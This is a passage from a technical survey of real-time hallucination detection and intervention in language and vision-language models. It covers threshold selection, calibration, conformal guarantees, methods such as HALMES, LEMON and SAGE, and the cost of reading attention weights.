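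That detector uses CUSUM, a standard method for noticing that a stream of measurements has changed. CUSUM adds up evidence over time instead of judging each score alone:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the latest score and *k* is a reference value halfway between the average scores of sound and hallucinated tokens. The alarm sounds when the running total *S* reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the values of *x* − *k* are −0.5, 0.8, −0.6, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. Then *S* is 0, 0.8, 0.2, 1.1, 1.8 and 2.6. The low score at the third step mostly cancels the isolated high score before it, and the three high scores at the end trigger the alarm.

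A better score shortens the delay more than accumulating evidence does. Replacing a linear classifier with a non-linear one cut the average delay from 30.8 tokens to 17.9, and adding CUSUM, which accumulates evidence across tokens, cut it further to 13.4.

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports much faster detection with a monitor of the model's internal activations. The monitor's score crossed a fixed threshold of 0.70 within about 1.2 tokens of the start of a factual error. Precision was 71.8% and recall 68.4% on hallucinated names and similar spans. The data and false alarm rates differ from Itkin's, so the delays are not directly comparable. The paper also recommends tracking false interruptions, the overhead of restarts and the quality of the responses that users see.

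### Weighing false alarms against misses

If the operator can quantify the harm from each kind of mistake, they can find the best threshold with a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the current passage is hallucinated, *F* the harm from intervening on a sound passage, *M* the harm from leaving a hallucination in place, and *e* the probability that intervening repairs a hallucination.

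Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. Intervening costs *F* if the passage was sound and *M* if it was hallucinated and the repair fails, so its expected cost is:

(1 − *p*)*F* + *p*(1 − *e*)*M*

Intervening is better when this is less than *pM*. Subtracting *p*(1 − *e*)*M* from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)*F* < *peM*, and solving for *p* gives:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *eM*)

Suppose a model summarises company reports. An invented figure does ten times as much harm (*M* = 10) as a needless rewrite (*F* = 1), and rewriting removes the error half the time (*e* = 0.5). The threshold is then 1/6, or about 17%. Intervening lowers the expected harm from 3.0 to 2.2 when the risk is 30%, but raises it from 1.0 to 1.4 when the risk is 10%.

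The threshold depends heavily on how often rewriting succeeds. If it succeeded only one time in ten, the threshold would rise to 50%. If every intervention also carries a fixed penalty *C*, such as one for extra computation, the numerator becomes *F* + *C*.

With the same penalties, a monitor can be useful even when most of its flags are wrong. In the earlier example, 43 correct flags would avoid 43 × 0.5 × 10 = 215 penalty units, while 123 false alarms would add 123. If the repair worked only 20% of the time, the penalty avoided would fall to 86 units and the monitor would do more harm than good.

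*F* and *M* also depend on what the intervention does. A visible warning on a sound sentence does little harm, while stopping the response loses all the sound text that would have followed. Missing a hallucination early in a response can do more harm than missing one late, because later sentences may build on it.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule works only if *p* is a calibrated probability, meaning that, for example, 80% of the passages the detector scores at 0.8 are hallucinated. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score from a calibrated detector would leave its AUROC unchanged, but the scores would no longer be calibrated.

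*HalluScan* (2026) describes a detector that ranked passages better than most of its rivals but was badly calibrated. Most of its scores fell between 0.05 and 0.20, yet 39% to 69% of the passages in that range were hallucinated. The 17% threshold from the example above would have let many of those hallucinated passages through.

Expected calibration error is a common measure of this problem. It groups passages by score, takes the gap between each group's average score and its actual share of hallucinations, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found an average error of 0.341, or about 34 percentage points, for classifiers that use hidden states to judge medical statements.

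The study tried two standard corrections, both fitted on labelled examples:

- Platt scaling passes the raw score *z* through a curve with two adjustable numbers, 1 / (1 + e^(−(*az* + *b*))). It reduced the average error to 0.135.
- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that can only rise with the score. It reduced the error to 0.234, probably because this more flexible method overfitted a small sample.

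Even after Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and writing style had a calibration error above 0.05, the conventional limit. For one model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. A threshold chosen on formal text could therefore be useless on casual text.

Calibration also fails when hallucinations are rarer in live use than in training. Hu and colleagues, for instance, gave the two classes different weights to correct an imbalance, so their detector's scores need not match the live rate. If only the proportion of hallucinations has changed, the correction is simple. The odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus its probability, and:

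corrected odds = odds from the score × live base odds / training base odds

Suppose a detector was trained on equal numbers of sound and hallucinated passages, but only 5% of live passages are hallucinated. A raw score of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4. The base odds are 1 in training and 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053 in live use, so the corrected odds are 4 × 0.053 = 0.21, which is a probability of 17%. The 17% threshold corresponds to a raw score of about 0.79.

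An operator can also choose a threshold without using probabilities. They can try each threshold on a labelled sample of live traffic, add up the losses from the resulting mistakes and repairs, and keep the threshold with the lowest total.

### The two thresholds in HALMES

Hu and colleagues chose the HALMES thresholds without assigning costs. They set a false positive budget *α* and looked for the thresholds that gave the highest recall within it:

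maximise recall, subject to false positive rate ≤ *α*

This rule does not need calibrated scores, but the operator still has to choose *α*, which means deciding how much harm false alarms do.

HALMES uses a high threshold to switch contrastive decoding on and a lower one to switch it off. Each switch also requires a preset number of scores beyond the relevant threshold, so that a single noisy score has no effect. The invented example below uses thresholds of 0.70 and 0.60 and requires two scores in a row:

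| Step | Score | One threshold at 0.70 | Two thresholds, two scores in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Off | Off |
| 2 | 0.72 | On | Off |
| 3 | 0.64 | Off | Off |
| 4 | 0.75 | On | Off |
| 5 | 0.78 | On | On |
| 6 | 0.66 | Off | On |
| 7 | 0.62 | Off | On |
| 8 | 0.57 | Off | On |
| 9 | 0.52 | Off | Off |

The two-threshold rule ignores the isolated spike at step 2 and avoids repeatedly switching the intervention on and off. It also starts the intervention later and keeps it on longer. The published algorithm is ambiguous about whether the scores must be consecutive. If they don't have to be, scattered false alarms would eventually switch the intervention on in almost any long response.

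Hu and colleagues compared settings by running Qwen3-VL-8B on a calibration set from AMBER, a benchmark for image descriptions. The gap is the difference between the two thresholds.

| False positive budget | Gap | Responses with a hallucination | Mentioned objects not in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 31% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 46% | 9.5% |
| 15% | 0.10 | 49% | 10.7% |
| 5% | 0 | 41% | 8.5% |
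| 5% | 0.05 | 45% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 0.15 | 46% | 8.9% |

The model hallucinated more with a larger budget, which lets the monitor intervene more often. This suggests that contrastive decoding can damage correct text when the monitor raises a false alarm.

As the gap widens from 0 to 0.15, the share of responses with a hallucination follows no clear pattern, going from 41% to 45%, then 31%, then 46%. All the shares in the table are whole percentages, which suggests a set of about 100 images. With so few, chance alone could easily move a result by five points. The researchers used the setting that scored 31%, which is likely to look better than it is because it was the best of six noisy results.

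The final test supports this doubt. With the same model and contrastive method, 37.3% of responses on 300 other AMBER images contained a hallucination, both with HALMES and with contrastive decoding at every step. Without intervention, about 35% did. On InternVL3.5-8B, however, HALMES reduced the share from 38.7% to 28.0%.

#### Why the intervention was on 70% of the time

In a test on 100 COCO images, HALMES kept contrastive decoding on for about 70% of decoding steps. The detector's published accuracy and the model's object hallucination rate imply that the detector should flag only about 23% of the objects mentioned.

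Live windows can end anywhere, not just before a noun, which may explain part of the difference. There are other plausible reasons:

- The switch is slow to turn off. If it stays on for 21 steps on average and off for nine, it is on 70% of the time, even though it rarely switches.
- Because position was a clue to the label in training, the detector may have learned to give later text higher scores, which would keep the intervention on once it had started.
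- The training captions came from the model alone. Contrastive decoding changes the text and therefore the attention patterns, so the detector may misjudge sound text that it helped to produce.

Hu and colleagues do not separate these effects. A developer could start by recording the raw scores with the intervention disabled. If most of them are above the upper threshold, the problem lies in the detector or its threshold. If few are, the switching rule or the intervention is more likely the cause.

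The timing still seems to matter. When the researchers switched contrastive decoding on at random for 70% of steps, 14.6% of the mentioned objects were not in the image. The rate was 14.7% with a fixed cycle, 13.1% with contrastive decoding at every step, and 12.3% with HALMES. These are averages over five contrastive methods.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds may not suit every model, input or stage of a response, and suggest thresholds that adapt during generation.

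### Stopping a response with LEMON

LEMON's intervention is simpler. Bar-Shalom and colleagues set a single threshold and stop the response the first time the detector's confidence falls below it, so the user receives only the text before that point. This extends the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. They trace that option to a 1957 paper by Chow. Raising the threshold stops more responses.

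Three numbers describe the result. Token coverage is the average share of each response that the user receives. Coverage is the share of responses the user receives in full. Selective risk is the share of the delivered text that is hallucinated, with every response weighted equally regardless of length.

Suppose the monitor checks two responses of ten tokens each. The first has no hallucinations, and the monitor lets it finish. The last four tokens of the second are hallucinated, and the monitor stops it after the eighth. Token coverage is (1.0 + 0.8) / 2 = 90%, and coverage is 50%. The delivered text includes two hallucinated tokens, so selective risk is (0 + 0.2) / (1.0 + 0.8) = 11%. Without the monitor, selective risk would have been (0 + 0.4) / 2 = 20%, so stopping reduced it by 44%.

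A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against token coverage at every threshold. An operator can use it to choose, for example, the threshold with the lowest risk that still delivers 90% of the text. For questions answered by Llama-2-13B, a model that LEMON had not trained on, withholding 10% of the text reduced the hallucination rate by over 43% and left 73% of responses whole. The other 27% must have lost an average of 37% of their length (10% / 27%).

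Of the 18 combinations of model and task, this one also gave LEMON its highest AUROC, 85.1%. Token probability scored 48.5% there, slightly worse than guessing. Averaged over all 18 combinations, LEMON's area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 8.9, compared with 12.3 for token probability. On business descriptions by Qwen2.5-3B, both methods had an area of 19.8.

Some of LEMON's benefit might come from shortening the responses. If hallucinations tend to appear late, cutting every response to 90% of its length would reduce the hallucination rate without any detector. Comparing LEMON with this baseline would show how much its timing contributes.

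A threshold for stopping generation is easier to test than one for contrastive decoding because stopping does not change the text before it. LEMON gives each part of a response the same score during generation as afterwards, so developers can test any stopping threshold on a saved set of complete responses. Contrastive decoding changes the text that follows, so developers have to generate new responses to test each new threshold.

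### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Choosing a threshold on a validation set gives an estimate of the threshold's error rate, but no guarantee for the next response. Conformal methods can provide such a guarantee under fairly weak assumptions.

#### Limiting false alarms per response

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, developed a method that also solves the problem of repeated checks. They wanted to stop models from reasoning at length about questions that have no answer, without interrupting them on questions that do. For hallucinations, the equivalent procedure would be:

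1. Collect *n* responses that are known to be sound.
2. Run the monitor on each one without intervening, and record its highest score.
3. Sort these highest scores from lowest to highest.
4. To limit false alarms to a share *α* of sound responses, set the threshold at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) in the list, rounded up.

With 99 sound responses and *α* = 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. A new sound response triggers an alarm only if its highest score is among the top five of the 100. If the new response comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

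The method uses only the highest score in each response, so the scores within a response can be correlated in any way. It also works with any kind of score, including a CUSUM total or a score based on attention features. A 5% limit needs a sample of at least 19 sound responses, and a 1% limit needs at least 99.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that swapping the new response with any calibration response would not change the probabilities. This assumption fails when the monitor runs on a different kind of text. Xie and colleagues used the same approach to set a threshold for a hidden-state classifier on school mathematics problems. With a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the false alarm rate was 3% on similar problems but about 31% on two less similar benchmarks. With Qwen3-14B, it rose from 6% to about 40%. In the same tests, a rule based on phrases that express uncertainty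 kept the false alarm rate below 10%.

Attention monitors may be especially vulnerable to changes in response length. Longer responses give the monitor more chances to produce a high score, and features such as the lookback ratio drift as the text grows. The responses used to calibrate the threshold should therefore be about as long as those in live use.

The 5% limit is also an average over many possible calibration sets, so the rate from a particular set can exceed it. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) gives a stronger guarantee that holds, with a chosen high probability, for the operator's own calibration set if that set is large enough.

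A simpler alternative is the Šidák correction, which lowers the false alarm rate allowed for each check. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, it allows a rate of 0.2% per check for 25 checks and 0.026% for 200. The correction assumes that the checks are independent and that their maximum number is known. When scores are correlated, it is usually stricter than necessary and misses more hallucinations.

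#### Guaranteeing recall

The same idea can guarantee recall instead. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) sets the threshold using only hallucinated examples. With 99 such examples, a threshold at the fifth lowest score has at least a 95% chance of catching a new hallucination, again assuming exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) develops a related recall guarantee for when the mix of inputs changes.

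A recall guarantee does not limit false alarms. In the earlier bell-curve estimate for lookback ratios on news summaries, catching 95% of the hallucinated tokens would also flag about 76% of the non-hallucinated ones.

#### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Sequential tests let a monitor check repeatedly without fixing the number of checks in advance. One kind, the e-process, starts at 1 and is multiplied by a new factor at each step. Each factor must average no more than 1 on sound text, given everything that came before. The chance that the product ever reaches 1/*α* is then at most *α*, however long the text continues. For a 5% limit, the monitor stops when the product reaches 20.

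*Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) uses this rule to detect watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written. The rule suits watermarks because their designers can work out how the test statistic behaves on unmarked text. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) relies on a stream of independent statistics with a known distribution. Attention scores on sound text are correlated and have no known distribution, so a developer would first have to model how each score depends on the earlier ones, and the guarantee would fail if that model were wrong.

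*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) applies a similar test during generation. The test assumes that each step adds a bounded amount of evidence and that the reference for comparison is fixed beforehand. It certifies that an answer is sufficient, but not that it is true.

Calibrating an attention monitor on the highest score in each response is therefore more practical. The operator needs to recalibrate whenever the model, the task or the typical response length changes.

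## What to do when a passage is flagged

A system can respond to a flagged passage by choosing a different continuation, adjusting the scores from which the model picks its next word, editing the attention weights, or deleting a word and trying again. It can also stop and deliver only the text written so far, as LEMON does. Any of these responses can damage correct text when the detector is wrong. A system can also lower its hallucination rate just by writing less, so tests on image captions also need to measure coverage, the share of the objects in a picture that the caption mentions.

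### Choosing among several continuations

All candidates for the next token share one attention pattern, so the Lookback Lens cannot rank them. Chuang and colleagues use it to rank longer continuations instead:

1. The model samples eight continuations of the text so far, each eight tokens long.
2. The software averages each head's lookback ratio over the eight steps of each continuation.
3. The classifier scores these averages, and the software keeps the continuation most likely to be factual.
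4. The process repeats from the end of that continuation until the response is complete.

The eight candidates share their first attention row, and the row that follows the eighth token belongs to the next chunk. A candidate's score therefore reflects only the effects of its first seven tokens. If the eighth is an invented figure, its effect on attention appears in the next chunk, after the software has accepted it.

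The method has no threshold. It makes a selection for every chunk, even when all eight candidates are sound or all eight are bad.

Chuang and colleagues trained the detector on news summaries and tested it on 1,000 articles from XSum, a different news dataset. GPT-4o found hallucinations in 414 of the guided summaries, compared with 510 when the model took the most likely token at each step, a 19% reduction. On Natural Questions, the share of correct answers rose from 71.2% to 74.2%. A response counts as correct there if it contains a reference answer, so the scoring would miss an invented detail added to a correct answer.

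The researchers repeated the procedure with other classifiers choosing among the eight candidates:

| What chooses the continuation | Correct summaries | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (most likely token each time) | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| Lookback ratios | 58.6% | 74.2% |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 48.9% | 73.0% |
| Text checker trained on the same data | 44.1% | 72.5% |
| Text checker trained on about 731,000 examples | 59.0% | 74.2% |

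Two of the classifiers also had eight candidates to choose from and produced no gain, so sampling eight candidates does not improve summaries by itself. The hidden-state result also fits the suspicion that leaked test data inflated that detector's accuracy on sliding windows.

The large text checker did about as well as the lookback ratios but used roughly 700 times as much training data. It gained more from longer chunks. With 16 tokens per chunk, it reached 62.1% on summaries, compared with 57.7% for the lookback ratios. A longer chunk gives a text checker a more complete statement to compare with the source, but it dilutes the attention signal from a single bad token. Four-token chunks worked well for the lookback ratios on questions (75.4%) but not on summaries (53.2%).

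Other qualities showed little sign of damage. In a test of multi-turn conversations, the score for faithfulness to earlier turns rose from 6.08 to 6.27 out of 10, and general quality stayed at 5.10. The faithfulness test had only 50 questions, so that gain could be due to chance. A detector translated from the 7B model also raised the 13B model's share of correct summaries by 3.2 points.

The main limit of selection is that at least one candidate has to be sound. If each of the eight candidates independently has a 30% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. At 5% each, it is only 34%. Real candidates are not independent, because a model will often misread a document the same way all eight times. Selection therefore works best on errors that the model makes only some of the time.

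A system could also keep the first continuation when its risk score is low and sample others only when it is flagged. This would leave most of the accurate text unchanged and save computation, but it would again require choosing a threshold.

### Contrastive decoding at risky moments

If *z* is a word's score in the model's normal run and *z*′ its score in the deliberately impaired run, contrastive decoding changes the score to:

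(1 + *α*) × *z* − *α* × *z*′

The model then turns the adjusted scores into probabilities as usual. The constant *α* sets the strength of the correction, and setting it to zero leaves the scores unchanged. The idea is that a word that scores just as well without a clear view of the picture probably comes from word patterns learned in training rather than from the picture.

Two invented cases, each with two candidate words and *α* = 1, show how this can help or do harm:

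| Candidate | In the picture? | Normal score | Score with distorted picture | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | No | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| cushion | Yes | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| pillow | Yes | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| blanket | No | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

In the first case, the model initially gives "lamp" a slightly higher probability than "cushion". The distortion hardly affects "lamp" but sharply lowers "cushion", so the adjustment raises the probability of "cushion" from 45% to 67%. In the second case, the model correctly favours "pillow" over "blanket" at first. But people expect pillows on a bed, so the word scores well even without the picture, and the adjustment lowers its probability below that of "blanket". Contrastive decoding can therefore remove a correct word because it was predictable.

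HALMES switches contrastive decoding on only when the risk of hallucination is high. Hu and colleagues added it to five published versions of contrastive decoding, which differ in how they impair the second run, and tested each with two vision-language models on 500 COCO images. Adding HALMES lowered the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture in all ten combinations. Averaged over the five versions, the share fell from 13.3% to 11.3% on Qwen3-VL-8B and from 14.2% to 12.4% on InternVL3.5-8B. Without any intervention, it was 13.8% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 16.1% on InternVL3.5-8B.

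#### Does the timing matter?

The smaller test that compared HALMES with random switching, on 100 images, also measured how many captions had an invented object and how many real objects they covered:

| When contrastive decoding is on | Mentioned objects not in the picture | Captions with such an object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.5% | 37.0% | 38.8% |
| Every step | 13.1% | 36.4% | 40.7% |
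| At random, 70% of steps | 14.6% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| When HALMES detects risk | 12.3% | 32.4% | 44.8% |

HALMES does best on all three measures, including coverage, so it did not reduce hallucinations here by making captions less complete. The random result is odd because one would expect it to fall between "never" and "every step", at about 13.5%. Either frequent switching is itself harmful, or the noise in this test is about as large as HALMES's 0.8-point gain over contrastive decoding at every step. The larger COCO test is better evidence that HALMES improves on intervening at every step, although that test had no random condition.

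Another result suggests noise. Removing the text-to-image ratio from the detector for InternVL3.5-8B lowered its AUROC by only about two points, but the share of invented objects in the captions rose from 10.0% to 12.6%, above the 11.9% with contrastive decoding at every step. A developer therefore has to measure the effect on captions directly rather than infer it from the detector's AUROC.

#### Harmed and rescued cases

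Hu and colleagues also found that, in most settings, HALMES rescued about 60% of the responses that were worse with constant contrastive decoding than with no intervention. But it spoiled some responses that constant intervention had improved.

The 60% probably overstates the benefit of good timing. Those responses were selected because they had turned out badly, so almost any change to the decoding would improve some of them by chance. Running the random schedule on the same responses would show how many.

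#### Mixed results on other benchmarks

On 300 AMBER images, using HALMES with each of five contrastive methods lowered the share of InternVL3.5-8B's responses that contained a hallucination. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it lowered the share for two methods, raised it for two and left one unchanged. With HALMES, all five methods on Qwen3-VL-8B did worse than ordinary sampling, with hallucinations in 37% to 40% of responses compared with 35.6%.

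The pattern was similar on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4o marks answers to varied questions about images. HALMES reduced hallucinations compared with constant contrastive decoding in eight of ten combinations. But on InternVL3.5-8B, only one of the five HALMES versions beat ordinary sampling. Scores on Bingo, which tests responses to biased or misleading inputs, hardly changed. On MME, which tests skills such as counting and reading text, total scores were 1% to 4% higher than with constant intervention, though colour recognition got worse in several combinations.

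HALMES is usually better than using contrastive decoding at every step, but that does not mean it is better than ordinary decoding. An operator should first check that contrastive decoding helps at all on their model.

### Correcting the attention weights

If unusual attention goes with hallucination, a natural idea is to make the attention normal again. Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MHSA*, trained a small neural network to do this for image models. A detector first reads the attention from the current output position to every image token, in every head. If it flags a hallucination, the second network computes a correction, and the model repeats the step with the corrected weights:

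corrected attention = original attention + correction

The model picks its next word after the correction, so the correction can prevent an error at that step. Training rewards corrections for stopping the detector from raising a flag, staying small, and leading the model to the right answer.

MHSA raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's F1 score on 3,000 of POPE's yes/no questions from 85.6 to 93.0, but it also made the model report more objects that were not there. Most of the gain came from objects that the model had previously overlooked. The published precision and recall imply that wrong "no" answers fell from about 340 to 100, while wrong "yes" answers rose from about 58 to 113. On questions about ImageNet pictures, wrong "yes" answers rose from 1.3% to 8.4% of all questions.

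Some of the three training goals matter more than others. Training without the reward for right answers lowered F1 to 84.2, slightly below that of the uncorrected model. A correction can therefore lower the risk score without fixing the answer. Because the correction is trained to lower that score, the score is useless for checking the corrected step.

The captioning version of MHSA has no reward for right answers, but it performed better than expected from the yes/no test. On Flickr30k, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 37.5% to 21.0%, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 86.6% to 83.3%. On COCO, these shares fell from 21.0% to 18.0% and from 56.4% to 55.1%. The COCO improvement could be chance if the test used only a few hundred images, which seems likely because the percentages are round.

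#### Checking attention at punctuation marks

Shukla and Kira (2026), in *SAGE*, intervene at fixed points in the text instead of waiting for a high risk score. Their trigger is any punctuation mark or simple conjunction, such as a comma or "and". These tokens often act as attention sinks and tend to mark the point where a caption moves from one object to the next. At each one, SAGE does the following:

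1. It picks out the nouns and adjectives written since the last trigger.
2. It maps where the trigger token attends in the picture.
3. It makes a second map with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to find which parts of the picture most affected the model's scores for those words.
4. It divides the area that the two maps share by the total area that they cover.
5. If the result is above 0.5, it sharpens the attention on the picture. Otherwise it spreads the attention out so that the model can draw on other regions.

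Suppose a head turns scores of 2 and 1 for two image patches into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Multiplying the scores by 1.8 sharpens the weights to 0.86 and 0.14, and multiplying them by 0.6 flattens them to 0.65 and 0.35. SAGE's main algorithm and its appendix give the two factors opposite labels, which matters to anyone implementing it.

The researchers chose these trigger points because 88.4% of hallucinations came within five tokens after a trigger. That figure should be compared with the share of all tokens that fall within the same distance, which is about 63% if a trigger comes every eight tokens.

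With LLaVA-1.5, 21.3% of SAGE's COCO captions contained an invented object, compared with 25.7% for the best of six other methods. SAGE's coverage on AMBER was also higher, at 57.2% against 52.6%. The choice of trigger seems to matter, since making the adjustment every ten tokens instead of at punctuation raised the COCO rate to 39.4%. Grad-CAM also seems to matter. Using attention alone, without Grad-CAM, gave a rate of 47.4%, close to the 50% that other teams report for LLaVA-1.5-7B with no intervention. This suggests that attention by itself was a poor guide to which adjustment to make.

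The headline figure averages two runs, one with captions of up to 256 tokens and one with captions of up to 512. A separate test of SAGE's settings gives 29.7% for the 512-token limit. If both tests used the same images, the 256-token limit must have given 12.9%. That gap would be surprisingly large, because LLaVA's captions usually end well before 256 tokens. SAGE is also of little use for one-word answers, which may contain no punctuation.

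### Taking back an invented object

A more direct approach is to check an object after the model names it and delete it if it looks invented. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) uses a logistic regression to score the risk that an object is invented, based on each head's attention to the image and to the opening marker, plus three measures of the model's confidence. Suppose the model has written "A dog sleeps on a sofa beside a lamp". If the risk score for "lamp" is above the threshold, the software returns to the point just before the word, blocks "lamp" and its synonyms, and lets the model continue from there.

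The evidence for this detector is stronger than for most. To test whether attention responds to missing visual evidence, the researchers hid 180 real objects and compared the effect with hiding an equal area elsewhere in the same picture. Attention in one head moved from the image to the opening marker, while attention in another moved from the marker to the object's name and the nearby text. Position explains only part of the detector's accuracy. Using only the position and type of object gave an AUROC of 79.4%, and comparing similar objects at similar positions lowered the detector's AUROC from 93.5% to 88.2%.

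Yang and colleagues chose a lenient threshold that accepts 90% of real objects in the calibration data. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture fell from 15.4% to 9.7% on COCO and from 7.8% to 4.4% on AMBER. Caption length hardly changed, and coverage on AMBER fell from 51.0% to 50.8%.

The quality of the detector made a large difference. Using only the model's confidence to trigger the same procedure raised the share of invented objects on AMBER to 8.5%, higher than with no intervention. A false alarm is harmful here because it bans the correct word and forces the model to write something else.

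Part of the gain on COCO may be specific to its labels, because the same automatic procedure labelled the training data and scored the test. The researchers also ran the unchanged detector on 4,500 pictures from NoCaps, which have separate human-verified labels. Among captions that these labels could check, the share with a confirmed invented object fell from 8.9% to 7.9%. The correction procedure rewrote part of 661 captions, and the number with a confirmed invented object fell by about 45. Some corrections will have gone uncounted because the labels do not cover every object. The gain was much smaller than on COCO, but the captions were also much shorter.

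#### Detecting the cause first

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang and colleagues choose a correction based on the apparent cause. When their logit-lens detector flags an object, the software hides the most-attended image patches and has the model describe the picture again. If the new description no longer mentions the object, the software keeps that description.

If the object is still there, a learned association is the likely cause. The software then generates the description again, mixing in the word scores decoded from the most-attended patch:

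mixed score = (1 − *α*) × score from the patch + *α* × score from the model with the patches hidden

Suppose the patch shows an oven and gives "oven" a score of 4 and "microwave" a score of 1, while the model gives them 2 and 3. With *α* = 0.5, the mixed scores are 3 and 2, so "oven" ranks first.

With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method cut the share of COCO captions containing an invented object from 49.8% to 26.8%. On AMBER, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 32.0% to 14.7%, while coverage stayed at about 51%. With Qwen2-VL-7B, the COCO figure fell from 31.4% to 24.0%. The gains are large, with no visible loss of content, but the method rewrites the whole description once or twice, so it suits systems that can hold a response back until it is ready rather than those that show users the text as the model writes it.

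### Ending a transcript when attention moves backwards

A monitor can use a simpler rule for speech, because a correct transcript should move forward through the recording. *NPUsper* runs the speech recogniser Whisper on short pieces of live audio. Whisper was trained on 30-second recordings and often repeats words or phrases when a piece is shorter. Other live systems pad the audio to avoid this, while *NPUsper* cuts off the repetition after it starts.

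For each new word, the system subtracts the previous word's attention over the audio from the new word's attention, then finds where attention rose most and where it fell most. Suppose a recording has four frames, and attention changes from 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. The largest rise is at the first frame and the largest fall is at the third, so attention has moved backwards. The system therefore discards the new word, keeps the earlier ones and stops decoding. It ignores punctuation and fragments of words, because their attention is too unclear to follow. The system has no risk threshold to tune, because it uses only the order of the two frames.

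The developers report accuracy comparable to that of systems that use padding. In their preliminary tests, deleting the hallucinated words from unpadded transcripts brought the error rate close to that of padded ones, so most of the errors caused by short audio were extra words that could be safely removed. Stopping also does less harm here than in a written answer, because the system can carry unfinished audio into the next round and try again. The rule would not suit speech translation, where attention can correctly move backwards because the two languages order words differently.

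### Choosing an intervention

The interventions differ most in what happens when the detector is wrong:

| Intervention | Trigger | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among eight continuations | None; runs on every chunk | Replaces sound text with another candidate, which may also be sound |
| Contrastive decoding with HALMES | High risk over recent tokens | Distorts word choice, often for many steps |
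| MHSA | High risk at the current step | Changes attention for one step and can turn a correct "no" into "yes" |
| SAGE | Punctuation or a conjunction | Sharpens or spreads attention that needed no change |
| Deleting an object | High risk at an object's name | Bans a correct word and rewrites what follows |
| Hiding image patches | Object does not match the attended patches | Hides part of the picture and rewrites the description |
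| *NPUsper* | Attention moves backwards | Delays the remaining words until the next round |

The cost of lost content is easiest to see in the results for deleting objects, because Yang and colleagues tested two thresholds on three models. The strict threshold accepts only 70% of real objects in the calibration data. The table restates their AMBER results per 100 real objects in the pictures. The numbers of invented objects are estimates from the published shares:

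| Model | No intervention | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0 real, 4.3 invented | 50.8 real, 2.3 invented | 38.2 real, 1.1 invented |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68.4 real, 5.5 invented | 55.6 real, 1.1 invented | 40.4 real, 0.7 invented |
| Shikra-7B | 51.1 real, 6.6 invented | 47.4 real, 2.1 invented | 37.3 real, 1.3 invented |

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the lenient threshold removes two invented objects and almost no real ones. Moving to the strict threshold removes about one more invented object but also loses 12.6 real ones, so it makes sense only if an invented object does at least ten times as much harm as a missing one. On Qwen2-VL-7B, even the lenient threshold loses about three real objects for each invented one removed. This loss can't be detected from caption length, which stayed at about 86 words on COCO with and without the intervention.

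For text based on a supplied document, choosing among continuations is the best-supported option. It produced a clear gain on new articles, and a wrong choice does limited damage. If the operator can run a large text checker, that checker is worth testing as the selector too. For image descriptions, deleting objects with a lenient threshold is a reasonable first choice when users see the text as it is generated, provided coverage does not fall much on the operator's own model. Hiding patches and rewriting is an alternative when users see only the finished text. For transcripts, stopping and transcribing the audio again has little downside.

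Contrastive decoding and attention correction need more caution, because both have increased hallucinations in some tests. Before using either, operators should compare it with no intervention and with the same intervention applied at random moments, and count the real objects it removes from the output as well as the invented ones. For yes/no questions, they should count wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers separately, because MHSA led the model to invent more objects and a single accuracy score would not have shown this.

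## The cost of checking every decoding step

A monitor adds work to text generation by reading the attention weights, computing features from them, running the detector and sometimes intervening. Reading the weights can be a large part of the work of detection, while running the detector adds very little. Interventions range from almost no extra work to several times the work of generating the response.

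### Why fast kernels hide the weights

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. The simplest attention code, the eager kernel, scores every visible token and writes the scores to the GPU's main memory. It turns them into weights there, then uses the weights to mix information from the tokens. A monitor can copy the weights from main memory. A fused kernel such as FlashAttention avoids these slow transfers to and from main memory by processing the tokens in blocks, keeping the intermediate numbers in a small, fast memory on the chip, and writing only the final mixture to main memory.

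The kernel can't even compute a final weight until it reaches the last block. If *s*(*j*) is a head's score for token *j*, the token's weight is:

e^*s*(*j*) / (sum of e^*s* over all visible tokens)

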